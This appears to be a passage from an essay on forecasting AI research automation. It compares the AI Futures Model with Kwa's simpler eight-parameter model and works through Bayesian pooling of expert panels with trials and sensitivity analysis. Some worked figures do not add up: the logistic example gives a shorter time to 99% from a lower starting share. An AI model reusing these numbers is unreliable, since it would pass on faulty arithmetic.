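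Their second disagreement was about adjusting values that the data do provide. Adjustments make it hard for readers to separate evidence from opinion, and authors can easily adjust towards the date they already expect. But even an unadjusted fit depends on the author's choices, such as whether to start METR's trend in 2019 or 2023. A forecaster who knows that companies have changed their training methods has good reason to prefer the later start.

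Later events support parts of both positions. The *AI 2027* team's corrections to its model moved the model's date by about five years, which justified distrust of its output. But in November 2026, METR's investigation of Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up research far more than the corrected model had predicted, so caution about this speedup could also produce large errors. Neither event tests the assumption that doublings get steadily faster.

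Authors can answer much of titotal's objection and still use their judgement if they publish the result from fitted values alone, then show how far each added dynamic or adjustment moves it. The AI Futures Project later did something like this when it reported how far steady doublings would move Kokotajlo's date.

Thomas Kwa chose another solution, which was to remove the disputed parts. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. The share of research tasks that AI automates, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research labour becomes

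L = H / (1 − f)

When 99% of tasks are automated, Kwa's model multiplies labour by 100. The model leaves out superhuman research taste and never reaches 100% automation. Kwa intended these assumptions to be conservative, but the model's median date for 99% automation is still in late 2032. The forecast of rapid automation therefore doesn't depend entirely on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model.

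Having fewer parameters makes the remaining guesses easier to find but not more accurate. Suppose AI automates 50% of research tasks today and effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate. If the automated fraction f follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the logarithm of f/(1 − f) rises by the same amount each year. If f was 20% two years ago, it will reach 99% in 6.6 years. If it was 10%, it will take 4.2 years. Few people could confidently say which of those two starting figures is right.

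### Combining a panel with a trial

Modellers who have both expert judgement and data can combine them with Bayes' rule, which weights each source by its precision. Touzet and colleagues recommend connecting elicitation with Bayesian methods in AI risk models. The calculation is short for a single quantity. For uplift, which is a multiplier, it works best in logarithms, because doubling someone's speed and halving it are then changes of equal size.

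Imagine that a panel of experts estimates an uplift of 2x, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. This gives a 95% range of about 0.75x to 5.3x. A randomised trial then finds 1.1x, with a standard error of 0.1. The weight of each source is one divided by its variance, so the panel gets 1/0.5² = 4 and the trial gets 1/0.1² = 100. The combined estimate is

(4 × ln 2 + 100 × ln 1.1) / 104 ≈ 0.118

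which corresponds to 1.13x. The trial almost completely determines the answer.

That calculation assumes that the trial measured the uplift the modeller wants. METR's first trial studied experienced open-source developers using early-2025 tools, but a modeller might want to know about researchers at an AI company using much newer ones. The true uplifts in the two settings could differ even if the trial was perfect. If the modeller expects the logarithms of the two uplifts to differ by typically 0.3, the trial's variance becomes 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, its weight falls from 100 to 10, and the combined estimate becomes 1.3x.

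| Typical difference between settings (log scale) | Panel's share of the weight | Combined estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.13x | 0.93x to 1.36x |
| 0.3 | 29% | 1.30x | 0.77x to 2.2x |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.57x | 0.74x to 3.4x |
| 1.0 | 80% | 1.78x | 0.74x to 4.3x |

A larger trial would hardly help once the settings differ. With a difference of 0.3, removing all random error from the trial would raise its weight only from 10 to 11. A smaller trial inside the right company would help much more. The figure of 0.3 is itself a judgement, but experts can discuss it concretely by comparing the tasks, tools and people in the two settings.

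The rule also assumes that the panel has no systematic bias. Developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the panel does the same, the modeller should reduce its estimate from 2x to 1.33x before combining, and the combined estimate with a difference of 0.3 becomes 1.16x. The modeller can also count the same evidence twice, because experts who have read the trial's results have already used them in their estimates. To avoid this, the modeller should collect estimates before the results are published or ask experts what they would have said without the trial.

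Finally, the two sources should be compatible. Here they differ by 0.6 in logarithms, about 1.2 times the difference typically expected from their stated errors, which is no cause for concern. If the panel had claimed a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap would be 2.7 times the expected difference. At least one estimate would then probably be wrong, and it would be better to find out why they differ than to average them into a number with a small stated error.

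### Choosing what to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each uncertain input affects a model's result. The simplest kind varies one input at a time across its plausible range. A more informative kind also shows how much learning more about each input would reduce the uncertainty in the result.

The table below uses the condition r × e × k > 1 as an example. The range for r runs from the lowest to the highest value implied by published estimates of efficiency growth. The range for e runs from the average, assuming uplift affects only labour, to the faster recent rise in the earlier example. The range for k is invented. All three are treated as independent 90% ranges on a logarithmic scale.

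| Quantity | Assumed 90% range | Share of total variance | Fall in overall standard deviation if its uncertainty is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.37 to 2.10 | 48% | 20% |
| Research effort per point of capability, e | 0.03 to 0.17 | 48% | 20% |
| Points per unit of log compute, k | 5 to 8 | 4% | 1% |

Another study of k, however careful, would be almost useless for this purpose. The other two quantities are equally important but need different methods. Company accounts that split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems could remove much of the uncertainty about r. Asking experts to guess those figures makes sense only while companies refuse to publish them.

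Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability to help estimate e, which the METR note also identifies as the most uncertain relationship. A company could randomly give staff an older or a newer model for each task. If the models were only one point apart, a trial the size of METR's first (246 tasks) would be far too small to tell a 9% gain from a 15% gain. With models four points apart, the difference on a logarithmic scale would be four times as large, and a trial of that size would usually detect it, whereas models one point apart would require 16 times as many tasks. Either trial would measure how quickly staff complete tasks, so the modeller would still need labour's share of research effort.

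Better elicitation is most useful when a quantity matters, a trial is impractical, and some people have relevant experience. A good candidate is whether small experiments predict what works at frontier scale. The answer would decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, and researchers at AI companies have seen many small-scale results succeed or fail at larger scale.

A sensitivity analysis can still misdirect effort, because its results depend on the ranges the modeller enters. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives its parameters log-uniform distributions, which treat equal percentage steps within a range as equally likely. If the return to research, r, had such a distribution between 0.3 and 3, it would have a 48% chance of exceeding 1. Lowering only the bottom of the range to 0.1 would cut that chance to 32%. If a modeller fixes r at 1,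 as in the original calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, a sensitivity analysis will assign it no importance.
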